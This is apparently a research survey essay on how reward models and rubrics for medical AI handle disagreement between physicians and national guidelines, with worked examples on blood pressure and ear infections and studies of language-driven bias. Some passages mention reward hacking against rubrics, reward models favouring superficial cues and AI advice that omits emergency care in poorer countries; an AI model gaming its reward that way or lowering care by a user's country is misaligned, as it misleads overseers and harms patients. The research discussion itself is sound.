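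Comparisons with other answers help, but the model needs several answers to the same prompt. With $m$ answers, raters can supply $m(m-1)/2$ vote shares. The model has $2m$ numbers to set, but two are arbitrary because shifting or rescaling all the scores changes no prediction, which leaves $2m-2$ unknowns. Two answers give one vote share for two unknowns, and three answers give three vote shares for four unknowns. The vote shares outnumber the unknowns only with five or more answers. If a dataset has only two answers per prompt, the model has to rely on similar prompts.

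The formula also assumes that the two scores in a comparison are independent, although the same physician judges both answers. If the 10% who object to metamizole were more generous than their colleagues, and valued it at 9 and paracetamol at 14, they would make exactly the same choices as before. But metamizole's 1% quantile would now be 9 and paracetamol's 6, so the cautious rule would choose the drug they reject.

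Many sets of scores can fit the same choices by raters. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) proved in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that, under mild conditions, only a weighted average of different groups' scores ranks answers the same way whichever set is used. For example, adding 8 to all of one group's scores still fits that group's choices. It raises every answer's average equally, so the ranking by average stays the same, but it can change which group has the lowest score. The result rules out maximising the worst-off group's score, and using a low quantile has the same weakness.

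Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method in a broad class, which includes most practical learning methods, can reliably estimate the variance of raters' preferences from anonymous comparisons. DPL produces an estimate anyway because it assumes a particular form for the scores. They leave open when that estimate is accurate.

Shirali and colleagues get around the problem by linking judgements from the same person, for which anonymous ID numbers are enough.

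Asking the same person the same question twice gives more direct evidence. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) compares how often two raters disagree with how often one rater disagrees with herself. The table applies this analysis to a panel that splits 70–30.

| What produces the split | Two physicians disagree | One physician, asked twice, disagrees with herself |
|---|---|---|
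| Every physician is unsure and picks A 70% of the time | 42% | 42% |
| 70% always pick A and 30% always pick B | 42% | 0% |
| 40% always pick A and 60% see no difference and guess | 42% | 30% |

A standard dataset contains only the middle column, which is identical in all three cases. The difference between the two percentages measures lasting disagreement. Letting physicians answer "no preference" would also identify the guessers in the bottom row.

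The method assumes that a physician's second judgement is independent of her first. If she remembers her first choice and repeats it, a guess will look like a settled norm. Persistent disagreement may also reflect a lasting misunderstanding, and Saravanan and colleagues acknowledge that not all of it is meaningful pluralism. They tested the method only on simulated data, with 512 ordinary judgements and up to 64 repeats per question. A medical developer would struggle to collect that many judgements for every prompt, but could collect repeat judgements on a sample of cases where national guidelines conflict.

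### Tests against real disagreements

DPL did worse when Zhang and colleagues tested it on disputes between ordinary raters. The original mean-and-variance version scored 0.549 in MultiPref and 0.573 in HelpSteer2 at separating disputed pairs from agreed ones, where 0.5 is guessing. It picked the answer raters preferred only 53% of the time in MultiPref and 57% in HelpSteer2, more than 10 points below ordinary reward models. The mixed instructions in the Anthropic data may have been an easier case because they pulled ratings in two clearly different directions.

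Zhang and colleagues improved the method by using information that the original loss discards. Their version predicts the whole distribution of raters' verdicts, including ties and whether a preference was slight or strong. A score difference under 0.5 counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong one. These cut-offs give the spread a fixed unit. Their version also allows the scores of two answers to be correlated. Its results rose to 0.615 and 0.582, while it predicted preferences as well as an ordinary reward model.

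A model that predicted the distribution of raters' 1-to-5 scores for each answer in HelpSteer2 did even better, at 0.648. Direct scores avoid much of the ambiguity of comparisons, but a physician who rarely gives a 5 can appear to disagree with other raters when she is only stricter than they are.

Later designs allow more complicated shapes than the bell curve, whose single peak in the painkiller example would be at 8.2, a score that no physician gave. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) predicts a probability for each of a set of discrete ratings, so it can represent several peaks. *Diffusion Reward Models* uses the technique behind many image generators. The model starts from random noise and gradually refines it into a score. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 scores, whose distribution can take any shape.

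On HelpSteer2, the diffusion model produced separate clusters of scores for 63.2% of answers that raters gave both low and high helpfulness scores, and for 37.6% of answers whose helpfulness scores were at most one point apart. The clusters therefore contain information about disagreement, but they also often appear when raters nearly agree. For correctness ratings, a fixed distribution that ignored the answer matched the human scores better than the diffusion model did on two of three measures.

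The same paper tested two uses of the spread. Penalising answers with a wide spread barely improved the choice among 32 candidates, from 57.64% to 57.80%. Leaving the least certain 30% of cases undecided helped more, raising accuracy on the remaining cases by 4.6 to 7.3 points on a test of helpfulness and harmlessness. This gives medical developers a reason to send uncertain cases to physicians instead of automatically choosing the safest-looking answer.

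Refusing uncertain cases also raised accuracy on mathematics problems by about 6 points. These problems have correct answers, so the spread there probably reflects gaps in what the model has learned rather than a conflict between people's standards. In practice, a wide spread can have either cause.

### Several reward models with different rankings

Another approach is to train a small set of reward models, each with its own consistent ranking, and give each a share of the vote. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, call such a set pairwise calibrated if its votes match the raters' vote share on every pair. If model $r_j$ has weight $\alpha_j$, the set's vote for A over B is

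$$\hat p(A \succ B) = \sum_{j} \alpha_j\, \mathbf{1}\{r_j(A) > r_j(B)\}$$

For the woman with a blood pressure of 134/84, two models together can reproduce all three vote shares exactly, which the single pooled model couldn't do. One model has the ranking of the 60% of raters who follow the American guideline and gets a weight of 0.6. The other has the ranking of the 40% who follow the European guideline and gets a weight of 0.4. Three equally weighted models would reproduce the cycle that no single set of scores can fit.

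Halpern and colleagues proved that a small set of models can closely match the vote shares of any population. The number of models needed to keep the average squared error below $\varepsilon$ grows only in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, however many raters there are. Finding a perfect set is computationally intractable in general, so they build an approximate set one model at a time. They train the first model on the vote shares, train the next on the remaining error, readjust the weights and repeat.

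They tested this on four datasets, one of which used scores from AI models instead of human raters. Sets of two to four models had a lower error than the best possible single model, and the gains tapered off at around six models. But the single model in this comparison gives the whole vote to the majority's answer. On a pair that splits 60–40, such a model has a squared error of 0.16, while a Bradley-Terry model that predicts 60% has none. The result shows that the sets captured part of the disagreement, but not that they captured it better than an ordinary reward model's probabilities do.

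The method also needs several raters for each pair, and a few raters give only a rough vote share. *Judging with Confidence* (2025), a paper on AI judges that predict how people's preferences divide, gives a formula for the standard error of that share. For a 70–30 split, the error is about 23 percentage points with four raters, and reducing it to 5 points takes 84 raters. Halpern and colleagues show that this noise adds the same amount to every set's expected error, so a developer with enough pairs can still identify the best set.

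A developer concerned about extreme models in the set can remove the worst outliers, and Halpern and colleagues prove that doing so does limited damage to calibration. They define an outlier as a model that disagrees with the raters well over twice as often as the best single model does. A model reflecting a national norm that differs from the majority's on a few contested items would not be removed.

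The developer can train a separate policy on each reward model in the set. The AI could then show the user several answers, pick a policy at random according to the weights, or use the policy that fits the user's stated preference. For the patient in Leeds, the last option requires a policy that follows British practice, and calibration doesn't guarantee that one exists. Calibration requires only that the votes add up correctly on each pair, so one model may follow American practice on blood pressure and Danish practice on ear infections, a combination that perhaps no physician on the panel follows.

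## Can the model apply each country's standard to its own users?

The woman in Leeds with a blood pressure of 134/84 will get British advice only if the AI has learned British practice and can tell that she lives in Britain. A developer could make both possible by labelling ratings and users with their countries. But prompts often reveal the country without a label. Americans call paracetamol acetaminophen, and their laboratories report blood sugar in different units, so someone who writes "paracetamol" or reports a blood sugar of 6.1 probably isn't American. A reward model trained on pooled ratings can learn to use such clues.

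### When the language decides

Suppose all the physicians in country A favour one answer to a clinical question, and all the physicians in country B favour the opposite answer. People in A speak English, and people in B speak their own language. A's physicians judge 95% of the English prompts, and B's physicians judge 90% of the prompts in B's language.

| Language of the prompt | Votes for A's norm | Votes for B's norm | Score gap |
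|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95% | 5% | 2.94 in favour of A's norm |
| B's language | 10% | 90% | 2.20 in favour of B's norm |

The reward model has learned both norms without country labels. With λ = 0.1 and a starting model that gives both answers equally often, the policy departs from the norm favoured in each language less than once in a billion answers, so a patient in B who writes in English gets A's norm.

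Mentioning where she lives may not help a patient in country B who writes in English. If country A's physicians also rated responses to the English prompts that mention B, and applied their own standard, the reward model has learned to favour A's standard in English wherever the patient lives.

The result also depends on how the developer assigns prompts to raters. If half the raters come from each country and the developer assigns prompts at random, raters from both countries judge each language equally often, so the model can't learn to associate either country's norm with a language. Some developers collect ratings in only one language. *CroCo* (2026), for example, describes a multilingual training method that uses a reward model trained on English preferences to rank answers in other languages. This saves money, but it could carry English-speaking raters' norms into every language.

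### Tests that change the language or the location

Wong (2026), in *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, described the same patient to Gemini 3.5 Flash in six languages, 30 times in each. The patient was 38 and had had headaches for two weeks, with blurred vision and morning nausea. The table shows how often the model recommended an emergency room instead of a doctor's appointment, first with no location and then with a sentence placing the patient in the United States.

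| Language | No location | United States |
|---|---|---|
| English | 30% | 40% |
| Arabic | 30% | 90% |
| Chinese | 20% | 97% |
| Spanish | 13% | 70% |
| Hindi | 0% | 73% |
| Japanese | 0% | 47% |

The AI rated the symptoms about equally severe in every language (7.7 to 8.0 out of 10). When Wong placed the English-speaking patient in Tokyo, the emergency-room rate fell from 30% to 7%, and in Mumbai it fell to zero. Translating the Japanese prompt into English raised the rate from zero to 37%, so poor comprehension of the symptoms probably doesn't explain the difference.

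Wong concludes that the AI infers the country from the language and applies that country's norms. Location clearly matters, but in the last column, where every prompt places the patient in the United States, the rate still ranges from 40% to 97%. Language must therefore have some further effect. Wong also tested only one model on one patient, and had no answers from Japanese or Indian doctors to compare with, so we don't know that 0% matches what they would advise.

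A French study found much less sensitivity to language. *Cultural bias in large language models’ ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines* (Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-o3, the French model Mistral Large and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 on 30 cases written for the study, in which an American guideline on brain and spine imaging conflicts with one from elsewhere. All three models followed the American guideline in 27 cases when asked in English, and in 24 to 26 when asked in French.

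The models' tendency to follow American guidelines even when prompted in French may be partly reasonable. The competing guidelines came from Britain, Canada and European societies as well as France, so a French prompt pointed to the competing guideline in only some cases. But even when the prompt named the guideline to use, the models followed it only 30% to 37% of the time if it wasn't American, compared with 77% to 87% if it was. Attaching the full text raised the figure for non-American guidelines to between 80% and 90%. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may have learned non-American guidelines better.

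Bazerbachi and colleagues suspect that raters contribute to the bias, because many of them judge answers by American rules. But they mostly blame the text that all three models learned from, which would explain why the French and Chinese models had the same bias. If they are right, a developer who recruits British raters is also working against a bias already in the starting model.

Results for bowel-cancer screening are similar. *Dr. LLM Will See You Now* (Zeng, Steinke and colleagues, 2025) put 54 cases to ChatGPT-4.5 from four countries. By local standards, the model was fully correct in 41% of cases in Romania, 50% in Canada, 56% in the United Kingdom and 63% in Italy. Switching to the local language left the Romanian figure unchanged and raised the Italian one to 65%. Neither Romania nor Italy had national guidelines covering every case, so surgeons there decided what counted as correct,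 and the gaps between countries may partly reflect how strict those surgeons were.

Even when a model's advice changes with the language of the prompt, the model may be giving a worse answer rather than following a different national standard. *Do LLMs Provide Consistent Answers to Health-Related Questions across Languages?* (2025) points out that online health information differs between languages partly because national policies differ and partly because much of the non-English material is poorer. In *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (2026), the language of the prompt affected the overall diagnostic score of every model tested except o3. A developer who sees different advice in Romanian therefore can't assume that the model has learned Romanian practice.

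### What reward models react to

All of those studies tested finished AIs. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models directly, but on general culture rather than medicine. For each of 8,576 prompts from ten cultures, the models had to pick the one culturally appropriate answer out of four. The best model was right 76.5% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

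To find out what the scores depended on, the researchers edited answers to questions about Arabic, Chinese and Spanish-speaking cultures. One edit changed the cultural fact that made the answer right. The others deleted the name of the culture, translated the answer or reworded it. Changing the fact affected the best models' scores most, while the weaker models' scores changed more with the superficial edits. A weak reward model might therefore favour an answer that mentions Britain and NICE over one that follows NICE's recommendations.

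Reward models may also score answers in one language consistently higher than answers in another. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) reports a bias towards languages with less training text, while the model used for *CroCo* gave similar average scores in each language. A uniform bonus for one language does little harm in ordinary training, which compares answers to the same prompt, usually in the same language. It would matter if the AI could choose between two languages, because it would learn to favour the higher-scoring one. Neither finding shows which country's norm a reward model ranks first within a language.

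### Should language change the answer?

Medical professionals disagree about whether a model should adapt its answers to local medical standards. Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*, surveyed 348 people in Germany, Spain and the United States, including 170 who worked in medicine. Respondents chose whether medical answers should be the same in every language or reflect the medical approaches of the culture whose language the user writes in. Among medical professionals, 65% in Germany, 53% in Spain and 43% in the United States preferred the same answer in every language. Only the German result differs significantly from an even split.

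The question ties culture to language, so we can't tell from the answers what these people think about countries. A German doctor could easily believe both that a Turkish speaker in Cologne should get the same advice as her neighbours and that this advice should follow German guidelines. Bui and colleagues themselves warn against using language as a stand-in for culture, since a question in Spanish might come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Mexico or a patient in Buenos Aires. Wong's division seems to be the sensible one, with language determining how the AI communicates and location determining what it recommends.

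### Giving the reward model the country

The explicit route makes the hidden context visible. The developer records each rater's country $c$ and trains a reward model $r(x, c, y)$ that takes it as an input, or trains a separate model for each country. The 600 raters who supplied the jury for the blood pressure case would then produce these gaps between answer X (a drug now) and answer Y (three months of diet and exercise first):

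| Country supplied | Raters who prefer X | Score gap, X minus Y |
|---|---|---|
| None (pooled) | 62.5% | 0.51 |
| United States | 85% | 1.73 |
| Germany | 25% | −1.10 |
| United Kingdom | 10% | −2.20 |

The policy needs the user's country as well. If only the reward model has it, training pushes the policy towards whichever answer scores best on average across users whose countries it can't distinguish. When half the training prompts come from Britain, a quarter from Germany and a quarter from the United States, the average gap is −0.94. The policy would then recommend diet and exercise to nearly everyone, including Americans, even though the reward model represents all three countries correctly.

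*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* describes one way to train the separate models. Training starts from a "global" reward model, trained on broad preference data, and continues on one country's ratings. The method changes that second stage in two ways.

The first is a filter that keeps a comparison only if the global model gives the answer preferred by the country's rater a probability of winning below some threshold, such as 50%. This removes comparisons on which the global model already agrees with the rater, so training concentrates on what is distinctive about the country.

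The second is a weight, which multiplies each remaining comparison's contribution to the loss:

$$W = \min\Big(1,\; e^{\,(r_{\text{global}}(y^+) - r_{\text{global}}(y^-))/T}\Big)$$

Here $y^+$ is the answer the country's rater preferred, and $T$ controls how quickly the weight falls as the disagreement grows. With $T = 1$, a rating that contradicts the global model by 0.4 points gets a weight of 0.67, and one that contradicts it by 2 points gets 0.14. The reasoning is that mild disagreements probably reflect real cultural differences, while strong ones are more likely to be errors or extreme opinions.

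That reasoning is risky for practice norms, because a norm can be right for a country even when it strongly contradicts the global model. Suppose the global model is the pooled model from the earlier example, which had a gap of 2.94 in favour of A's norm on English prompts. A rating in favour of B's norm then gets a weight of 1/19. If 90% of B's physicians favour B's norm and 10% favour A's, the weighted votes are 0.047 for B's norm and 0.1 for A's. Weighting alone would teach B's own reward model that 68% of its physicians prefer A's norm.

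Adding the filter prevents this by discarding the 10% who agree with the global model, but it also makes B's physicians look unanimous. A developer who wanted B's real vote share would do better to train on all of B's ratings for contested items, weighted equally.

### Results from seven countries

The ratings came from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), for which 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers from many countries talked to AI models, often about values or controversial topics, and scored 68,371 answers. An anonymous ID links each score to the participant's profile. The participants were lay people judging ordinary conversations, so their ratings contain no information about clinical norms.

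The researchers trained models for Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada, and tested each on choices by other participants from that country. They did this with two global models, a small one from OpenAssistant and a larger one called Tülu 3. The table gives average accuracy.

| Training | OpenAssistant | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Global model, no country data | 58.6% | 62.6% |
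| All of the country's ratings, equal weights | 62.1% | 62.9% |
| Best variant of the new method | 63.4% | 63.0% |

For OpenAssistant, ordinary training on the country's ratings accounts for most of the improvement, and the filter and weights add 1.3 points. For Tülu 3, the whole improvement is under half a point. Tülu 3, the larger model, does about as well with no country data as OpenAssistant does after ordinary country-specific training. This suggests that much of what OpenAssistant learned from Chileans or Canadians was which answers people like in general. Training a model on Canadian ratings and testing it on Chileans would help settle this, but the paper's main comparisons don't include that test.

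The filter also reduced accuracy to 46.9%, worse than guessing, when used alone with OpenAssistant. A model trained only on disagreements with the global model learns to disagree with it. In the examples the researchers examined, the comparisons with the most weight often concerned tone, style or depth of explanation, and rarely facts.

The study included countries with more than 20 participants and held out about 15% of those participants for testing, so accuracy for the smallest countries may rest on only three or four people. *DiverValue-Bench* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a larger benchmark built from PRISM, shows geographic gaps in how well AI models match users' stated preferences, and overall averages hide these gaps. But its 1,396 users come from 74 countries and regions, an average of 19 each, so many of the gaps between individual countries could be due to chance.

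Medical panels would face the same shortage. If 25 clinicians from one country each made about 36 comparisons, the MOOVE average, they would supply about 900 in total. Only about 45 of those (5%) would be on contested items, and those 45 would have to cover every area of medicine, including ear infections, blood pressure and intensive care.

### Protecting the worst-served group

Some methods keep one policy for everybody but change its goal. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, train a reward model $r_u$ for each group $u$ and then look for the policy that does best for whichever group it serves worst:

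$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{u}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The method needs only a record of which rater made each choice, not group labels. It starts with several reward models and assigns each rater to the one that best predicts her choices. It then retrains each model on its own raters' choices and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. In a test with 60 simulated raters of two kinds, it sorted all of them correctly after four rounds.

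The same paper shows that a single reward model quickly becomes less accurate at predicting a group's choices as that group becomes a minority. When the two groups were the same size, the model predicted the second group's choices correctly 70% of the time. That fell to 49% when the first group was twice as large, and to 42% when it was ten times as large.

The policy results are less clear. In one experiment, the worst-group policy's answers beat the starting model's 57.5% of the time by the first group's standard and 60% by the second's. A policy trained with a single reward model scored 55% and 45%, but that reward model had learned from a ten-to-one mixture of raters, while the worst-group method had learned from equal numbers of each kind. When the single reward model also learned from equal numbers, its policy scored 56% and 52%, much closer to the worst-group policy. GPT-4 simulated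 the raters and judged the answers, and the test used only 50 prompts.

One answer can often satisfy all the simulated groups, such as a positive film review that is also short. There may be no answer that satisfies different countries' practice norms. If half the users need answer A, the other half need answer B, and the wrong answer is worth nothing, the best the policy can do for the worst-served group is to give each answer half the time. If both groups rate a compromise at 0.6, on a scale where their own norm scores 1, the policy gives everyone the compromise. In the blood pressure case, that could mean three months of diet and exercise for both American and British patients, although neither country's guideline recommends that.

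The result from Shirali and colleagues applies here too, so the group that looks worst served may only have lower numbers.

### Inferring the standard from a few choices

A model can infer which group a user belongs to from her earlier choices instead of asking her. In variational preference learning, one network condenses a user's past comparisons into a short list of numbers, and the reward model takes that list as an extra input. Group preference optimisation trains an extra module on many users' choices to predict a new user's preferences from a few examples.

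How well this works depends on which choices the model has. Suppose a physician is equally likely to follow A's norm or B's, and sticks to her norm 90% of the time. If she picks A's answer in one contested case, the probability that she follows A rises to 90%, and a second such choice raises it to 99%. A routine case doesn't change it. If 5% of cases are contested, a random sample of 30 has a 21% chance of including no contested cases.

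Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, compared eight methods on three datasets, two of which used simulated users. Training a separate reward model for each user was a strong baseline. The best method, which learns from all users together but adjusts for each one, improved on it by up to 6%. Its loss for each comparison is

$$-\alpha \log P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x, u) - (1-\alpha)\log P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x, u_0)$$

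where $u$ is the user, $u_0$ is a generic user, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. A developer could put countries in place of users, which would let a country with 45 useful comparisons borrow everything else from the whole panel.

On the one dataset with human raters, who compared summaries of Reddit posts, most methods performed about the same. Those raters seldom disagreed with the majority, so there was little to personalise. On one of the simulated datasets, a user agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. For this user, the ordinary reward model performed poorly, the separate model performed well, and the method with the best average performance fell in between.

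Group preference optimisation needed between 30 and 300 choices from a new user to perform nearly as well as a model trained on all of that user's data. Using the reward model of the most similar existing user worked barely better for new users than the ordinary model.

Personalising also weakened the model's other abilities. When Dong, Hu and colleagues took a reward model that was already good at safety and reasoning and trained it further on individual users, its results on tests of those abilities fell by up to 20%. The loss appeared on the simulated datasets, where users disagreed a lot, and hardly at all on the summaries. A British reward model that gets British blood pressure advice right but misses dangerous drug doses more often would be worse overall, so developers should test each country's model on questions that have the same answer everywhere.

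These methods can infer the norm a physician works under from her choices between answers, but they have a further problem with patients. A parent's choices, for example, reveal what the parent likes to hear, which has little to do with what NICE recommends.

### Travellers, migrants and wrong guesses

Guessing a user's country from their language fails for people who live where another language is dominant. Wong gives the examples of a Hindi speaker in San Francisco and an English speaker in Tokyo, and proposes that the AI ask where the user is whenever it doesn't know. This adds one message to the conversation, and the short delay is harmless for most contested questions, such as whether to treat a blood pressure of 134/84.

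In an emergency, the AI shouldn't wait for the user to say which country they're in. It usually doesn't need to, because physicians everywhere want someone with crushing chest pain to get help at once. The phone number does depend on the country, but if the AI isn't sure which one applies, it can tell the user to call the local emergency number.

A user's location doesn't always show which country's standard to apply. A German family on holiday in Leeds whose son has an earache can buy only what British pharmacies stock, but a doctor in Berlin will do the follow-up if the earache lasts. The AI might have to combine British advice on what to give him tonight with German advice on what to do next week, and a label that assigns each user one country can't represent that combination.

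Even a correct label may not be enough for the model to apply the user's local standard. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) warns that a model given local guidance may still rely on what it learned in training, or may follow the guidance when the guidance is wrong.

### A lower standard for poorer countries

The AI did not advise Wong's patient in Mumbai to go to an emergency room, although it rated the symptoms nearly 8 out of 10 for severity and identified dangerous pressure inside the skull as a possible cause. Indian doctors might send such a patient to a clinic first, or the AI might only have learned to associate India with less care. Because the output is the same in both cases, a developer trying to respect local norms might be pleased with it even if the second explanation is true.

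An older test found differences between countries that no local norm could justify. *Applications of large language models in cardiovascular disease*, a review, describes a study in which researchers asked Bing Chat what to do about a heart attack. Its answers complied with first-aid guidelines only 16.8% of the time in the United States, and about half as often in Gambia (8.6%) and India (7.3%). The answers often didn't mention calling an ambulance or starting resuscitation, and some gave the wrong emergency number.

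Adapting to local custom can also go too far. Bui and colleagues cite a benchmark whose creators object that medical AIs default to Western treatments in Africa, where they say about 80% of people rely on herbal medicine for primary care. An AI that talks to people about the remedies they use will probably be more helpful. But if it recommended herbs instead of antimalarial drugs for a child with malaria, it would withhold what Wennberg called effective care.

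Country-specific ratings can unintentionally teach a model a lower standard of care. A physician in a rural clinic may mark down an answer that recommends a brain scan because the nearest scanner is a day's drive away. The reward model for her country then learns to prefer answers without the scan, and the policy stops mentioning it even to a patient in the capital who lives next to a hospital with a scanner. The developer could avoid this by including answers that recommend the scan and explain what to do if there is no scanner nearby, so that the rural physician can choose one of those instead of marking down the scan.

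## Do written rubrics and clinical guidelines settle the disagreement?

A physician who picks one answer over another leaves no record of her reasons. If she writes a rubric instead, she has to state her standard. For example, she might require that advice on an ear infection say when to return to the doctor. Other physicians can then read that criterion and object to it. Their differences shift to which criteria to include, how much weight to give each one, and what rules to use for dropping disputed criteria.

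### From a list of criteria to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe how a rubric can replace a reward model trained on comparisons. Each prompt $x$ has its own criteria. The policy writes several answers, an AI judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

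Here $c_j$ is 1 if answer $y$ meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. Criteria can also describe faults. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives faults negative weights and gives an answer credit for avoiding them.

A language model can write the criteria instead of physicians. Gunjal and colleagues had GPT-4o write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical prompt, based on a reference answer. The researchers set the weights: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. Whoever wrote the reference answer therefore supplied much of the standard.

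In a separate test on HealthBench prompts, a model trained on AI-written rubrics scored 35.9% on HealthBench when the AI had seen reference answers and 32.0% when it hadn't. Training on the HealthBench physicians' own rubrics gave 34.8%. But HealthBench also grades models by those physicians' criteria, so the test can't show whether physicians elsewhere would accept what the models learned.

Deciding how much each criterion should count is also a clinical judgement. For *CLR-voyance* (2026), four clinicians edited AI-written rubrics in 230 case reviews and reordered the criteria in almost all of them. They moved clinical content to the top, and those who reviewed spine cases added criteria, such as examining the patient first.

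Marks also depend on which judge applies the rubric. In the method that worked best for Gunjal and colleagues, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one mark from 1 to 10, so it balances conflicting criteria using weights that nobody sees. Judges can differ even when a criterion is explicit. One rubric in *Judging the Judges* (2026) required answers to state that nobody should override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow, yet AI judges gave very different marks to an answer that argued the opposite.

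### One patient, two weightings

Suppose an American and a British physician write a rubric for the woman with a blood pressure of 134/84. They include each other's criteria but disagree about the weights.

| Criterion | American weighting | British weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends starting a drug now | 7 | 3 |
| Says that she doesn't need a drug | 3 | 7 |
| Advises on diet and exercise | 5 | 5 |
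| Says when to measure her blood pressure again | 3 | 3 |

If every answer gives the advice in the last two rows, the scores are as follows.

| Answer | American weighting | British weighting |
|---|---|---|
| X, drug now | 15/18 = 0.83 | 11/18 = 0.61 |
| Y, three-month trial, then a drug if needed | 8/18 = 0.44 | 8/18 = 0.44 |
| Z, no drug | 11/18 = 0.61 | 15/18 = 0.83 |

Changing the weights reverses the order of X and Z. No answer can score 1, because the top two criteria contradict each other. Y is what the European Society of Cardiology recommends, but it comes last under both weightings because nobody who follows that guideline helped write the rubric.

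An answer that explains the difference between countries and asks where the woman lives would also score 0.44. If the physicians added a criterion worth 8 points for asking, that answer would score 16/26, or 0.62, and beat the best of the others (0.58) under both weightings. The criteria physicians think to include can therefore matter more than the weights they assign.

Averaging the physicians' weights can leave a small gap between X and Z, which training can amplify. With three American physicians and two British ones, the top two criteria get average weights of 5.4 and 4.6, so X scores 0.74 and Z scores 0.70. Gunjal and colleagues train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which in its standard form subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If half of a group of answers are X and half are Z, X gets +1 and Z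 gets −1, whether the original gap was 0.22 or 0.04. The British physicians' weights then have no effect on how strongly training favours X.

### Where HealthBench's criteria came from

HealthBench is the best-known medical rubric. Its 262 physicians covered 26 specialties and had practised in 60 countries, according to *HealthBench*, an article in the National Law Review. That averages only about four per country. They worked on it for 11 months, as *Health-SCORE* (2026) notes, and produced 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations.

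Each criterion belongs to a particular conversation and is worth between −10 and +10 points. An AI judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the sum of their points divided by the highest possible total. *GAPS* (2025) objects that the physicians gave no transparent reason for ranking one criterion above another and no formal link to medical evidence.

Some of the criteria conflict. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) closely examined 79 of the conversations. In one, a breastfeeding woman who takes sertraline for postpartum depression asks how to feel less groggy. One criterion subtracts 10 points for recommending a change to her dosing schedule without telling her to consult her psychiatrist first. Another adds 7 points for suggesting that she split or skip a dose, so a response could gain and lose points for the same advice.

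Hisada and colleagues say such contradictions arose because OpenAI merged several physicians' rubrics. The physicians may have come from different countries or disagreed about antidepressants. Either way, a model trained on this rubric would learn to avoid the advice, because the 10 points against it outweigh the 7 points for it.

### What a consensus filter removes

OpenAI also published a subset called HealthBench Consensus, which covers 3,671 conversations and uses only 34 criteria, many of them general. A criterion applies to a conversation only if a majority of several physicians considered it appropriate there. In OpenAI's comparison, seven models scored 83% to 93% on this subset and 32% to 60% on the full benchmark, so the physicians mostly agreed on things that models already did.

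A filter like this can remove a practice norm before anyone grades an answer. Suppose 60% of physicians follow one norm and 40% follow another, and each physician approves only criteria that match their own norm. The table shows how often a criterion passes when a developer consults randomly chosen physicians.

| Rule | Criterion that 95% support | Majority's norm | Minority's norm |
|---|---|---|---|
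| Two of three approve | 99% | 65% | 35% |
| Both of two approve | 90% | 36% | 16% |
| All three approve | 86% | 22% | 6% |

A stricter rule makes both the majority's and the minority's criterion less likely to survive, but it reduces the minority's chances proportionally more. The majority's criterion is 1.8 times as likely to survive as the minority's under the loosest rule and 3.4 times as likely under the strictest. The resulting rubric also makes the profession appear more united than it is, because the graders never see the criteria they would have disagreed on.

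Even so, HealthBench's physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases when they applied the consensus criteria. Vague wording may be one reason. Borgohain and Mariathas had three AI models classify the criteria, and the models labelled about 70% as normative, meaning they require a value judgement rather than a check of facts. Physicians can agree on such a criterion and still apply it differently. For example, *Health-SCORE* has a criterion that answers should follow "the latest clinical guidelines related to the condition". An American and a British doctor would both endorse that criterion for the woman with a reading of 134/84, but approve opposite answers.

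Developers can also filter out disagreement before anyone writes a criterion. When Lyu and colleagues built their physician-verified dataset, three physicians compared each pair of answers and were unanimous on 55.2% of pairs. For the rest, the developers took the majority's choice and had GPT-5.1 draft criteria to match it. One physician then revised the draft and another checked it, and the two usually agreed within a round or two. But the majority vote had already removed a dissenting physician's preference from almost 45% of the rubrics.

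A developer could keep the conflicting criteria instead. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) has AI models write criteria from the perspectives of several roles and deletes only exact duplicates, because an AI that merged similar criteria or resolved conflicts might introduce its own bias. The conflicts then remain in the rubric, and how they are resolved depends on the scoring rule.

### Criteria written by the public

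OpenAI researchers tried both approaches with members of the public instead of physicians. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (January 2026) published criteria from about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each participant saw up to 20 prompts on contested subjects, such as whether a universal basic income would help the American economy. They ranked four answers, rated six criteria from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this), and could add their own criteria. After cleaning, 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria remained.

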